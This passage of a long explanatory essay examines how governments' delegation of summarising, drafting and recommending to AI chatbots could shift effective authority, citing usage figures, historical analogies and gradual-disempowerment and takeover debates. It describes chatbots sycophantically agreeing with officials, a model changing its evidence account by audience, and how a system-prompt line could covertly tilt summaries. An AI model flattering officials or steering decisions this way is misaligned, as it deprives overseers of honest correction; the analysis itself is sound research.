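# How small delegations to AI systems inside government can add up to a shift in power

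## How government decisions are divided into tasks that AI systems now perform

Officials in many governments now use artificial intelligence to search files, sort correspondence, summarise reports, draft letters and suggest what to do. Most of the tools are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. An official still signs the result and is legally responsible for it. Researchers and campaigners have begun to ask whether real control over decisions may still shift away from officials, gradually and without anyone ordering it. Ministers have always relied on staff to read and write for them, but a handful of commercial models can now do this for thousands of offices at once, which no member of staff ever did.

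### One decision, step by step

In an invented case, an environment ministry has to decide whether small shops must take back empty drinks bottles and refund a deposit on each. Under the law, the minister "may" exempt some kinds of shop. The ministry asks for the public's views and receives 9,000 replies in twelve weeks.

The minister has formal authority, the legal right to make the decision. The word "may" also gives her discretion, the freedom within the rules to judge a case or choose between options. She could exempt village shops, or kiosks, or nobody. But she will not read 9,000 replies, and much happens before the file reaches her desk.

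A junior official first sorts the replies. About 3,000 are copies of one letter from a retailers' campaign, and he has to choose whether to log them as 3,000 objections or as one objection with 3,000 signatures. He also picks the headings (cost, litter, hygiene, access for disabled customers) and files any concern that fits none of them under "other". These choices determine what the ministry will treat as an issue and how important each issue looks.

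A colleague searches for past evaluations, promises to parliament, and results from deposit schemes abroad. Her search determines what evidence the team knows about. If she misses a study of village shops in a neighbouring country, nobody working on the decision after her is likely to notice, because nothing they read will show that it is missing.

Then someone summarizes the responses, in twelve pages for the team and two for the minister. The summary might say, "Most respondents supported the scheme, although some small shops raised concerns about cost," or it might say, "Small shops, which would pay for the scheme, mostly opposed it; support came largely from people who would not pay." Both could be accurate, but they differ in framing, which is the choice of what to put first, stress, omit or treat as settled. If the minister reads only the two pages, the writer of the summary determines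 what the minister learns about the public's views.

The team now lists the options: apply the rule to every shop, exempt shops below a certain floor area, wait two years, or drop the plan. In practice, whoever writes the list decides what the minister chooses from, because she can ask for a fifth option only if she thinks of it herself. Whoever drafts the published response decides which reasons go on the record, where courts and retailers can later quote them, and whether the government "will" review the scheme or only "intends to". A covering note recommends the exemption by floor area, and its writer sets the default, because the minister can accept the recommendation by ticking a box but needs a reason, and probably a meeting, to reject it.

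The minister can still refuse, ask questions or send the whole file back, and the decision is legally hers alone. But she shares effective authority, which is the practical ability to determine what is decided, regardless of who signs. She has a good deal of it, and so do several people who are not named in the published response.

An AI system can take over any of the tasks that come before an official signs a decision, including searching, summarising, sorting, drafting and recommending. Delegation here means handing one of these tasks to an AI system while an official still signs. Lawyers also use the word for a formal transfer of legal power, which does not happen when an official asks a chatbot for a summary.

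Human review means that an official checks the AI output before anyone uses or signs it. The amount of work involved varies widely. One official might read 300 of the 9,000 replies to test the summary's claims, while another might read only the summary, fix a clumsy sentence and send it to a superior. Both have reviewed it, but only the first had much chance of noticing that the summary left out the complaints about hygiene.

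Apart from its subject, the example is mostly realistic. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, lists twenty AI uses so common that agencies need not report each instance. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) includes categorising incoming emails, searching agency information, summarising a lengthy report and generating first drafts of documents and briefings. The list does not include devising options or recommending one, although the first draft of a briefing may well contain both. In Britain, Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025) describes tools that help civil servants brainstorm as well as draft and review. It also describes a health service tool that summarises studies of how people use services, with the tool's users reviewing and editing the summaries.

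### Preparing a decision and making one

Some government software goes further and decides the case. For example, a program can assess a benefit claim and issue the refusal with no official involved. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems whose decision rules people write directly in code. In such systems, the discretion that individual officials once exercised case by case moves into the software.

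The same paper reviews earlier classifications of government AI, based on whether a system suggests a judgement to a human, takes over some of the judging, or replaces human judgement altogether. Rystrøm and colleagues find these classifications too coarse, because a system that "suggests" may produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of prose. That difference is large for the bottle scheme. Prose can overstate or understate a risk just as a score can, but it can also stress one thing and leave out another while every sentence in it is true.

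Some laws specifically regulate decisions that automated systems make alone. The argument that power shifts gradually mostly concerns systems that prepare a decision for someone else to sign.

In practice, agencies have trouble telling the two apart. Under President Biden, US agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed the test to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of the agencies' own filings, identifies 32 uses that lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, including tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI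 use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden rules, said a principal basis "can be really hard to tell". She thought it much easier to establish whether AI is part of the decision process at all. A machine summary of 9,000 replies would probably not be flagged under the newer test, though it would be hard to deny that it significantly influenced the minister.

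### What the official figures count

The United States keeps the most detailed public tally of government AI use. Federal agencies outside defence and intelligence must list their AI "use cases" every year, and OMB publishes the combined inventory. The April 2026 edition lists 3,611 use cases for 2025, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

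How fast the total grew is less clear. Global Government Forum reports a rise of 105 per cent in a year, while Brookings reports 69 per cent. They use different totals for 2024. Global Government Forum starts from 1,757 entries and Brookings from about 2,130, a figure inferred from its percentages. Neither rate is a good measure of new use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting and had made no major change in what it did with AI. Roughly 9 per cent of all the entries describe uses that agencies had already retired.

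Large agencies, those with more than 15,000 employees, accounted for 76 per cent of the entries on the list in 2025, up from 69 per cent the year before, and five of them accounted for over half of all entries. Brookings puts the average at 211 entries for a large agency, 48 for a midsize one and five for a small one. These differences partly reflect what the agencies do and partly how much money and staff they have.

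The inventory records almost nothing about tasks like those in the bottle example, because of how OMB defines an entry. Each entry is a use case, meaning a scenario in which an agency uses AI, however many people take part. For the twenty common uses, which include first drafts and summaries, an agency need only file one collective report, separate from its individual entries, unless it judges a particular use to be high-impact. An agency where twelve people draft with a chatbot can therefore file the same line as one where 20,000 do. A few agencies give more detail. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with estimated numbers of software licences for these everyday uses, but a licence shows only that someone is allowed to use a tool. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot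 or Gemini to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Most everyday delegation presumably happens through these chatbots and so falls outside the 3,611 individual entries.

The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, does not appear in OMB's inventory, but it publishes its own figures for GenAI.mil, a platform it opened in December 2025 to give staff access to commercial models. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million people using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). The claim of daily use is doubtful, because later that month, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced that the department's policy search tool would also move to the platform, it said that 1.6 million people had ever used GenAI.mil (CDAO,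 2026). The newest figure, reported in late September and attributed to a senior defence official, is for a specific period: more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The platform began with Google's Gemini, and by September the department was adding ChatGPT and Grok for some three million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

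Michael also gave an example of how people use the system. A staff member who owes Congress an annual report loads all the papers into it and asks for a draft, and a job of 200 staff hours takes five. He offered the numbers as an illustration and cited no measurement, but the staff member in his example is delegating several steps at once. Some of the 195 hours saved would surely have gone to typing and formatting, but staff would have spent others reading the papers and choosing what Congress should hear about first.

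The British figures are self-reported. The *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), which drew 343,961 responses from 102 organisations at a response rate of 59 per cent, asked staff how much time they thought they had saved by using AI tools. The headline score for an hour or more a week was 27 per cent, which the official publication defines as the median of the organisations' scores. Press reports, such as Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, present it as a share of all respondents. That share may be lower than 27 per cent, because the tax authority and the work and pensions department, two of the biggest employers in the service, each scored 22 per cent. The science and technology department scored 57 per cent. Staff answered in September and October 2025, so the survey is a year old.

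Other British figures also measure time saved. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament reported that a trial in 12 departments saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Modern Civil Service says that Assist, a drafting tool with more than 5,800 users among government communicators, saves three hours a week. Time saved is a poor guide to influence, because a chatbot may save an afternoon on meeting notes that nobody reads and almost no time on the one sentence that a minister remembers.

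### What officials ask

Only officials' prompts, the instructions they type, would show which tasks they hand to AI systems, and very few prompts are public. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an interim study by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Germany and Switzerland, gathers most of what has become public about ministers' prompts.

The magazine New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. The seven prompts included questions about which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The podcast question has no bearing on government decisions, but the answer to the one about businesses could easily influence policy, since a lack of skills calls for a different programme than high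 costs do. The government refused later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day using chatbots, especially Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the model loose ideas, asks it to order them and add two or three more, then thinks about the result and repeats the process, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his official prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as federal minister. Both statements can be true only if thinking about his subject is not part of his job as minister. The chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said publicly that he tried an AI tool, which he did not name, on a pension bill and was astonished when it offered specific wording.

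These are anecdotes about three politicians, two of whom chose what to disclose. They do suggest that delegation reaches the top of government and extends to the options step, as with Wildberger's two or three extra ideas. The missing prompts matter because small changes in them can change the answer. AlgorithmWatch ran a small set of tests with prompts like those officials might write. In one, the model reversed its account of which policy the evidence most strongly supported when the prompt named a Christian Democrat politician as the audience instead of a Social Democrat. Other similar changes did not have this effect.

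None of these sources counts delegations, so none supports a claim that officials have made millions of them. The Pentagon counts prompts. The War Department reports "tens of millions" from 1.3 million users in five months, and CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a figure of more than 57 million from a Pentagon office's LinkedIn post. That is about 44 prompts per user, or two a week, which suggests many occasional users. Redbox, an in-house assistant that the British government has since dropped, was receiving 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. A prompt may have nothing to do with a decision, like Kyle's question about podcasts, and five prompts may all be part of one line of thought, as with Wildberger. If one Pentagon prompt in fifty handed over a task within a decision, the total would pass a million.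 "Millions" is therefore plausible, but the true share of prompts that delegate such a task is unknown.

People who accept all these figures can still disagree about whether the minister with the bottle scheme has lost power. On the accumulation view, many small delegations add up to a loss of human authority, even if nobody intends it. On the control view, her power passes to the people who choose, configure or own the model. On the ordinary-administration view, law, hierarchy and slow adoption keep authority with her and her officials, as they did with earlier tools and staff.

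## The view that small delegations add up to a loss of human authority

People who hold the accumulation view expect the minister with the bottle scheme to keep signing, while what she signs depends less and less on her and her officials. They do not expect anyone to deceive or overrule her. The argument has five steps, and much of its force comes from how sensible each step looks to the people who take it.

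1. Each delegation saves time and makes sense by itself. The ministry has 9,000 replies to read, and an AI system can sort them more cheaply than temporary staff and perhaps more consistently than a tired junior official.
2. The system comes to select the evidence and the options. Nobody has to plan this. A tool that has sorted the replies is the obvious tool to summarise them, and after writing the summary it has most of what it needs to draft the options and the covering note.
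3. Checking falls behind the volume of output. The ministry can now run more consultations, but its officials read no faster than before. Going back to the replies themselves would use up the hours that the tool was supposed to save.
4. Skills and staffing adjust. A ministry that can handle a consultation with three people will not keep nine, and recruits who have never sorted replies by hand may not recognise a bad sort.
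5. Signing becomes ratification. The minister can still refuse, but she would need an alternative, and nobody in the building has prepared one.

Each delegation also makes the next one look more reasonable, because fewer officials can still check the work and the alternative is a slow job by people who are out of practice. Officials give up authority without ever deciding to, because each choice they face is between a faster process and a slower one, and an official who prefers the slower one has to explain the delay. Since the law has not changed and the minister still signs every decision, courts and parliament have no obvious moment at which to object.

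Some of this has already happened. Officials report saving time, and they use AI systems to search, summarise and draft, which involves selecting evidence. The official figures do not record how often an official would have selected differently, or how much of the output anyone checks. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, give some reason to think that checking will be weak. It is still mostly conjecture that ministries will lose skills and staff as a result, and that officials will eventually ratify the systems' judgements instead of making their own.

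The conjectural steps need evidence of their own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about a much larger claim, that humanity could permanently lose control of its future. They argue that delegation alone does not establish such a loss, because people may keep real decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The same applies to a single ministry. If its officials read 300 randomly chosen replies in every consultation and can still run one without the tool, the minister's authority can remain largely intact even after the first two steps are complete.

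Computer models of the process cannot supply the missing evidence. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). In the simulation, delegation weakens human capacity, and weaker capacity leads to more delegation. Capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if institutions adopt safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These periods follow from equations that Sahoo chose, without data from any ministry's records, so they show what the conjecture implies if it is true.

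### Emperors and their secretaries

The most detailed version of the argument is about imperial China. To explain how a ruler could keep the throne but lose control of the government, *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes *auctoritas*, the formal right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process information. In Niu's account, *potestas* is close to effective authority because whoever does the reading, ranking and drafting can often determine the outcome without holding the right to decide it. An emperor held all the *auctoritas*, but he could not see conditions across a large territory or read every memorial (an official's written report to the throne), so he depended on people who did this for him.

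Niu argues that power moves to those people because of verification cost, the time and effort needed to check an output against the underlying record. When approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it, a sensible ruler approves the draft and comes to depend on whoever wrote it. Niu illustrates this with three dynasties and matches each to a part of a modern AI system.

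The first story comes from the end of the Qin dynasty, in the third century BC. The chancellor, Zhao Gao, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked whether the chancellor was mistaken. Some officials said nothing, some said it was a horse and some said it was a deer. According to the historian Sima Qian, Zhao later prosecuted the ones who had said deer, and after that the whole court was terrified of him. Niu reads the episode as a loyalty test that made dissent dangerous. Officials now knew they would be punished for honest reports, so they stopped giving them to the emperor.

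Niu compares this with the way developers train chatbots on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot until it scores well with the reward model. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. A minister who asks whether her favourite exemption would work may therefore get a yes. The AlgorithmWatch test in which a model reversed its account of the evidence for a politician of another party fits this prediction, although similar changes to the prompt had no such effect.

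The match is loose, however. In the story, the emperor is right about the deer and the frightened officials side with the chancellor. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the emperor. A minister who consults one hears her own opinion again with better arguments, which may lead her to a bad decision, but the opinion is still hers. She loses a source of correction, but no rival gains power as a result. Niu proposes requiring a counter-argument alongside every important output and a record of how the official chose between them, which would help make up for the lost correction.

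The Tang dynasty gives a closer parallel. After the eighth-century An Lushan Rebellion, the emperors began using palace eunuchs to carry military orders to commanders faster than the regular bureaucracy could. These messengers became commissioners who decided which memorials the emperor saw first and which waited. They could sometimes influence his decisions through timing alone, without forging anything. In Niu's illustration, if a report of famine reaches the emperor after he has approved a military campaign, the famine plays no part in his decision.

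Here the modern counterpart is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before the language model writes its answer. Software converts the question and every document into long lists of numbers and measures how close they are. A common measure is cosine similarity,

(q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q is the list for the question and d the list for a document. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The system ranks the documents by score and passes only the top few to the model. Suppose that it keeps ten, and that the foreign study of village shops comes eleventh because its wording is unusual. The official sees ten relevant documents and an answer based on them, and nothing on the screen suggests that an eleventh existed.

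Unlike the eunuchs, who delayed documents for their own purposes and gained power by doing so, a ranking formula has no purposes and gains nothing from its position. It is also easier to audit. Niu proposes that for important outputs the system should save a list of the documents it found but excluded, with a standard code for the reason. An auditor could then check whether the system regularly leaves out one kind of evidence. If the ministry keeps the old index and settings, the auditor can also rerun the search.

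The third case is about drafting. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister to hold all executive power himself, which meant he also took on the prime minister's paperwork. The dynasty came to rely on a Grand Secretariat, whose members read incoming documents and attached a slip with a proposed reply to each. The emperor could approve the slip or write something else in vermilion ink. According to the official Ming history, the emperor approved what the secretaries proposed and dismissed what they rejected. Approving a proposal was easier than rejecting it, because rejecting it meant thinking the matter through again.

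This is very nearly the minister's position when she reads a covering note and can accept its recommendation by ticking a box. Whether a secretary or a language model wrote the note makes little difference to her choice. Niu also cites *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The case only partly supports the argument. The lawyer who signed the brief didn't catch the invented precedents, but the other side and the court looked them up and could not find them. Few ministerial briefings are checked this closely by a paid opponent.

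The intermediaries in these stories all had patrons, rivals and careers, and they pushed for years in directions that suited them. Without that self-interest, it is less clear why thousands of small influences should favour anyone in particular. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that an AI system's output can depart from what a government wants because of biased training data, design mistakes or a badly defined objective. Any of these could tilt the system towards one conclusion, even if it has no interests of its own. We cannot tell from the history whether many such tilts would add up or cancel out.

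Because AI systems have no interests of their own, rulers also lose some of their defences. An emperor could dismiss a secretary, promote his rival or ask one secretary to inform on another, but none of this works on software. When a draft goes wrong, the official who signed it takes the blame and the system stays in use.

Niu chose the three dynasties because each isolates one mechanism, so they cannot show how often rulers lost control in this way. Some rulers regained control. In the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, Qing emperors had officials send confidential reports directly to them, bypassing the ordinary document channels. Niu lists studies of this system in the bibliography but does not discuss it in the argument. The omission matters because the system suggests that a ruler who notices the problem can sometimes build a second channel and check one against the other.

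### Fewer failures, or fewer that anyone hears about

Niu also looks for signs of the mechanism in recent data. If digital administrations absorb their failures internally, fewer of those failures should become public as the administrations grow more digital. The study covers ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. Its record of failures is the AI Incident Database, a catalogue compiled from press reports and other public sources. Its measure of digitisation is the Online Service Index, the part of the United Nations' e-government rating that covers public services online. The main model can be written as

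incident(i, t) = a(i) + b × online services(i, t − 1) + c × t + error.

The outcome is 1 if the database records any AI incident in country i in year t, and 0 otherwise. The term a(i) gives each country its own constant, so the model compares each country with itself over time. The term c × t allows for a trend that all the countries share. The table shows b, the coefficient of interest, for three models, two with this yes-or-no outcome and one with the rate of incidents. It also includes a separate result on education and the AI workforce.

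| Outcome | Predictor, one year earlier | Coefficient (standard error) | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident, linear model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| Any incident, conditional logit | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 |
| Incidents per million people, logged | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |
| Concentration of AI talent, logged | Human capital | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 |

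The UN index runs from 0 to 1. In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 goes with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database records an incident that year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval, adjusted for the small sample of ten countries, that runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of one. The conditional logit, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others. In those countries, the same rise goes with roughly half the odds of an incident. Only the conditional logit result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" and treats the results as suggestive.

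Even that may be generous. The outcome includes any AI incident in the country, so a private company's failure counts as much as a ministry's. The UN publishes its index every two years, and the paper does not explain how it fills in the missing years of its annual data. According to the abstract, the analysis controls for growth in the AI sector, but the main results table lists no such control. The appendix tests a different variable, the contrast between coordinated and liberal market economies.

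The third row has 80 observations, as many as the first, so it must include years with no incidents. Yet Niu describes it as the rate of incidents once at least one has become public, and takes the near-zero coefficient as a sign that digitisation affects whether failures become public but not their scale. If digital states were keeping failures from becoming public, the overall rate in this row should fall too, and there is no sign of that in the estimate.

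Even if the association is real, it could simply mean that capable states have fewer failures. Niu raises this possibility and concedes that the data cannot rule it out, because an administration that fixes its problems leaves the same clean record as one that hides them. To support the view that failures are being hidden, Niu cites two scandals in highly digitised countries. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated debt notices and left them to prove that the debts were wrong. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits, with dual nationality among its indicators. In Niu's account, Dutch case officers kept the right to review individual files but could not in practice undo the suspicion that the algorithm had attached to a family.

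The Dutch case is the paper's closest thing to modern evidence that a human reviewer can become a formality, although the officers were dealing with a risk classification, not drafted prose. Neither scandal settles what the coefficients mean. Both are well known because hidden errors eventually became public, and a state with few public incidents because little goes wrong does not produce a public inquiry. A better test would need a measure of error that does not depend on publicity, such as the share of appeals that citizens win or the results of routine audits. If a state digitised and its public incidents fell while its audited error rate stayed the same, Niu's reading would gain support. If both fell, the state would probably just have become better at its job. Without such a measure, the rival reading fits the numbers equally well.

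The data also do not directly test the accumulation view. The Online Service Index rates what citizens can do on government websites, which is weak evidence of who drafts a minister's briefings, and most of the years studied came before officials had chatbots. Hidden failures also would not prove that authority had moved, since ministers in full control can hide failures too. Niu's case therefore rests mainly on the history, especially the Ming secretaries.

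### Why a state might stop answering to its people

Niu describes a ruler losing control of the government, while *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary people might lose control over both rulers and officials. In its scenario, AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government because it does the work better or more cheaply, and institutions that used to serve people slowly stop serving them. The scenario involves neither a hostile machine nor a sudden jump in what AI can do.

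Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments answer to the public partly because of elections and courts, and partly because they have needed people's cooperation. Workers paid taxes, clerks ran offices, and soldiers and police carried out orders. Any of them could withhold that cooperation, for example by striking, which could cut off revenue, or by refusing to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did most of this work, governments would lose these practical reasons to listen to the public, even if elections continued. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their citizens.

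On this account, a delegation can matter even when the AI system's output is perfectly neutral. The junior official who sorted the replies on the bottle scheme had very little power, but when his superiors told him to log 3,000 letters as one, he might have objected or told a journalist. A sorting tool will do neither unless someone designs it to. Handing a hundred thousand such posts to AI systems might make a government less dependent on its staff, even though handing over one makes no difference.

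However, the mechanism depends on people leaving. While an official still signs, and enough colleagues remain who could refuse to cooperate, the state needs them as much as before. The historical comparison is also inconclusive, since Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. This suggests that institutions built while a government needed its people can survive after it no longer does.

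The main published objection is that gradual disempowerment is not a separate danger. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats it as a useful way of looking at two familiar dangers, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and the concentration of power in a few human hands. The reasoning is roughly that if the systems do what their controllers want, the controllers gain whatever power everyone else loses, and if the systems do not, the problem is misalignment. The essay identifies no scenario that disempowers everyone without relying on misalignment and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup. It makes a partial exception for systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, which it calls a distinct and possibly plausible case.

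Defenders reply that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, people could lose influence even if every system were aligned. The ministries and companies that the systems serve were never closely aligned with the public, and they kept to the public interest partly because they needed the public. If "aligned" means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, the danger disappears, but only because the definition rules it out.

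A related objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would ask where an arrangement was heading and refuse it if it would make them irrelevant. The bottle minister could ask whether her team still checks its summaries, and an honest system with access to the ministry's records could tell her that it does not. Defenders of the view reply that developers are not seriously trying to build systems loyal to one individual, and that current systems serve institutions at least as much as people. Competition could also discourage a minister from acting on the warning, because she would have to pay for extra staff while other departments worked faster with fewer.

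Others suggest that the state could tax AI companies, or that everyone could own shares in them. Either would protect people's incomes, but the money would not by itself restore the leverage that people had as workers and taxpayers, because a government that depends on taxes from a few AI companies is quite similar to a rentier state.

The objection about concentrated power is the most damaging one to the accumulation view when the delegations are small. If officials lose influence because a system reliably does what its supplier or the prime minister's office wants, the supplier or that office has gained influence, and "nobody intended this" is a poor description. The accumulation view fits best where a system's bias comes from training that no one fully understands and no one is steering the result.

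### How citizens react to the idea

Voters could interrupt the process if they noticed it and objected. Wuttke and colleagues explain why they may notice late. They use principal–agent theory, which studies what happens when one party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, and cannot fully watch how the agent does it. Handing government work to AI creates three tensions in their account:

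- Assessability is whether the principal can understand how the system reached a result.
- Dependency is whether the government can still take the work back after it has let its own experts go.
- Contestability is whether anyone can effectively challenge the result, for instance through an appeal that a person hears.

The three tensions lead to what they call "failure by success". Early uses of AI save time and money, so the public approves and the government extends them. As it does, it loses the staff and expertise it would need to question the system, and the drawbacks become clear only once it is hard to go back. A tool that performed badly from the start would be less dangerous in this respect, because the government would probably drop it.

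To test how people respond, Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through the survey platform Prolific and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three short descriptions of government at work, one each on tax, welfare and bail. The researchers assigned one of five versions at random. In one, human officials did most or all of the work. In another, AI did it, with clear benefits such as faster refunds. The other three described the same benefits and added a paragraph about a problem with assessability, dependency or contestability. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control, on scales from 1 to 7.

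The version with only benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5, although it described AI doing routine work well. Versions that added a problem raised that sense much further, to 5.43 for both dependency and assessability and 5.36 for contestability, and lowered trust below the level for human officials. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of people who read about one of the problems wanted the state to use less AI.

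The small rise in the benefits version is the more informative result, because its tax description doesn't say that anyone has lost control. The other versions come close to saying so: the tax description on dependency says the state has become "dangerously dependent on AI", and the one on contestability calls the human auditor "a mere rubber stamp". Readers who then agree that "we are losing control" may only be showing that they understood the text. The experiment also had no version in which human officials were equally secretive or hard to challenge, so it cannot separate dislike of AI from dislike of bad administration. The wording also accounts for part of the gain in trust, since one of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions" and the benefits version had just described quick ones.

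Wuttke and colleagues report that 45.4 per cent of people in the human version wanted more AI, and that the same percentage felt a lack of control. They use the lack-of-control figure as the baseline for a rise to 81.6 per cent in the dependency version. The match may be a coincidence or an error, so the averages on the seven-point scale are safer to rely on.

All of these results concern what citizens feel. Nobody observed officials at work or measured who determined a tax assessment, a benefit or a bail decision. Citizens could feel that people have more or less control than they actually do. For example, they could feel in control while ministers sign papers that nobody has read. The pattern suggests that public resistance might be weak while the benefits are new and become strong once the problems are obvious, as "failure by success" would predict. But that prediction is about years of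 experience with government services, and the median participant spent six and a half minutes on the survey.

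## The view that power passes to whoever controls the model

People who hold the control view accept much of what the accumulation view predicts about drafts and summaries, but they object to calling the result a shift in power. Suppose a model makes small shops sound slightly more worried than they are. The minister with the bottle scheme may decide differently because of it, yet nobody has gained what she lost. The shops do not know about the exaggeration and could not restore it if the next version of the model dropped it. Influence that nobody directs can do plenty of harm, but on the control view it becomes power only when someone can set its direction, for example by adding an instruction to stress the cost to business in every summary.

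An investigator who took this view would still want to know how much of the model's wording reaches the signed decision, who can change that wording, and whether the officials who rely on it would notice a change.

This view rests on the claim that AI strengthens whoever uses it. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, call AI a "power-enhancing technology" for this reason. They describe a new US programme that rewards contractors for using AI to reject requests for medical treatment that the government considers wasteful. They point out that the same software could serve the opposite policy and shorten the wait for treatment that patients need.

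In a ministry, however, it is not obvious who the user is. The junior official types the request, but other people chose the model, wrote its standing instructions and decided which files it can search. If their aims differ from the official's, the tool may give them more power and the official less. Schneier and Sanders see a similar risk in legislatures. Staff can use AI to argue for what their own representative wants, but if they use it mainly to put the party leadership's policies into legal language, they hand their power to the leadership.

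### Where someone can steer the output

The developer makes the earliest choices, when it trains the model. It selects the text the model learns from and the ratings that teach the model which answers to prefer, so it influences how the model writes summaries in every ministry that buys it. Buyers depend mostly on what the developer publishes about the model. This often includes a "card" that summarises the training process, the known risks and some test scores, as OMB's director, Russell Vought, explains in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo to federal agencies. Nobody in the ministry could tell from a card whether the latest training had changed how the model describes shopkeepers. The developer might not know either, unless it had tested for that.

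The developer usually also writes the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. Any customer can read the policy and see when it changes. It hardly matters for a bottle scheme, but it can matter a great deal for other uses, as the US government's dispute with Anthropic over weapons and surveillance showed in 2026.

A system prompt is much easier to change. It contains standing instructions that the model receives before the official's question. The developer can write one, as can a contractor that builds a tool on the model or the agency that deploys it. If the minister's political adviser asked the ministry's digital team to add the line "emphasise the burden on small businesses", the change would take a minute and affect every later summary. The digital team could see the instruction, but officials reading the summaries would notice only that small businesses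 seemed unhappy.

Whoever manages the document collection, usually the agency or its contractor, has a similar power over evidence. If someone removes the folder of foreign evaluations, the system cannot find the study of village shops. Niu proposes saving a list of documents that a search found but excluded, but this would not help because the search would never find the study. An administrator with access to the change log could discover the removal, but only if she thought to look.

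The supplier decides when to update the model. A new version may summarise more cautiously, or put objections first, even if no one at the ministry asked for that. Officials may read about the update in a release note, but they will learn how it changed their summaries only if someone runs the same replies through both versions and compares the results. Vought's memo only asks agencies to "consider requiring" fresh disclosures when a supplier adds new features or components.

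The contract determines how much of this the agency can inspect or forbid. Procurement officials negotiate it with the supplier, and political leaders can impose terms on every agency at once. Auditors and legislators can often obtain the contract later. But the company that signs may not be the one that built the model. Vought notes that agencies commonly buy through resellers and software integrators, and that what they can learn then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate through the intermediary.

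A developer can influence thousands of offices through training, but would have trouble targeting one exemption in one country's bottle scheme. Someone who can edit the ministry's system prompt can do that with almost no effort. So the person best placed to tilt the summary behind a particular decision probably works in the government. That is one reason much of the American writing on control is about presidents.

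### Leaders who need fewer officials

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the main limit on presidents has been practical, and thinks that AI could remove it. Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would give orders in the Oval Office and nothing would happen. One person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. Officials can delay an order, interpret it narrowly or quietly resist it, and many do not know what the president wants.

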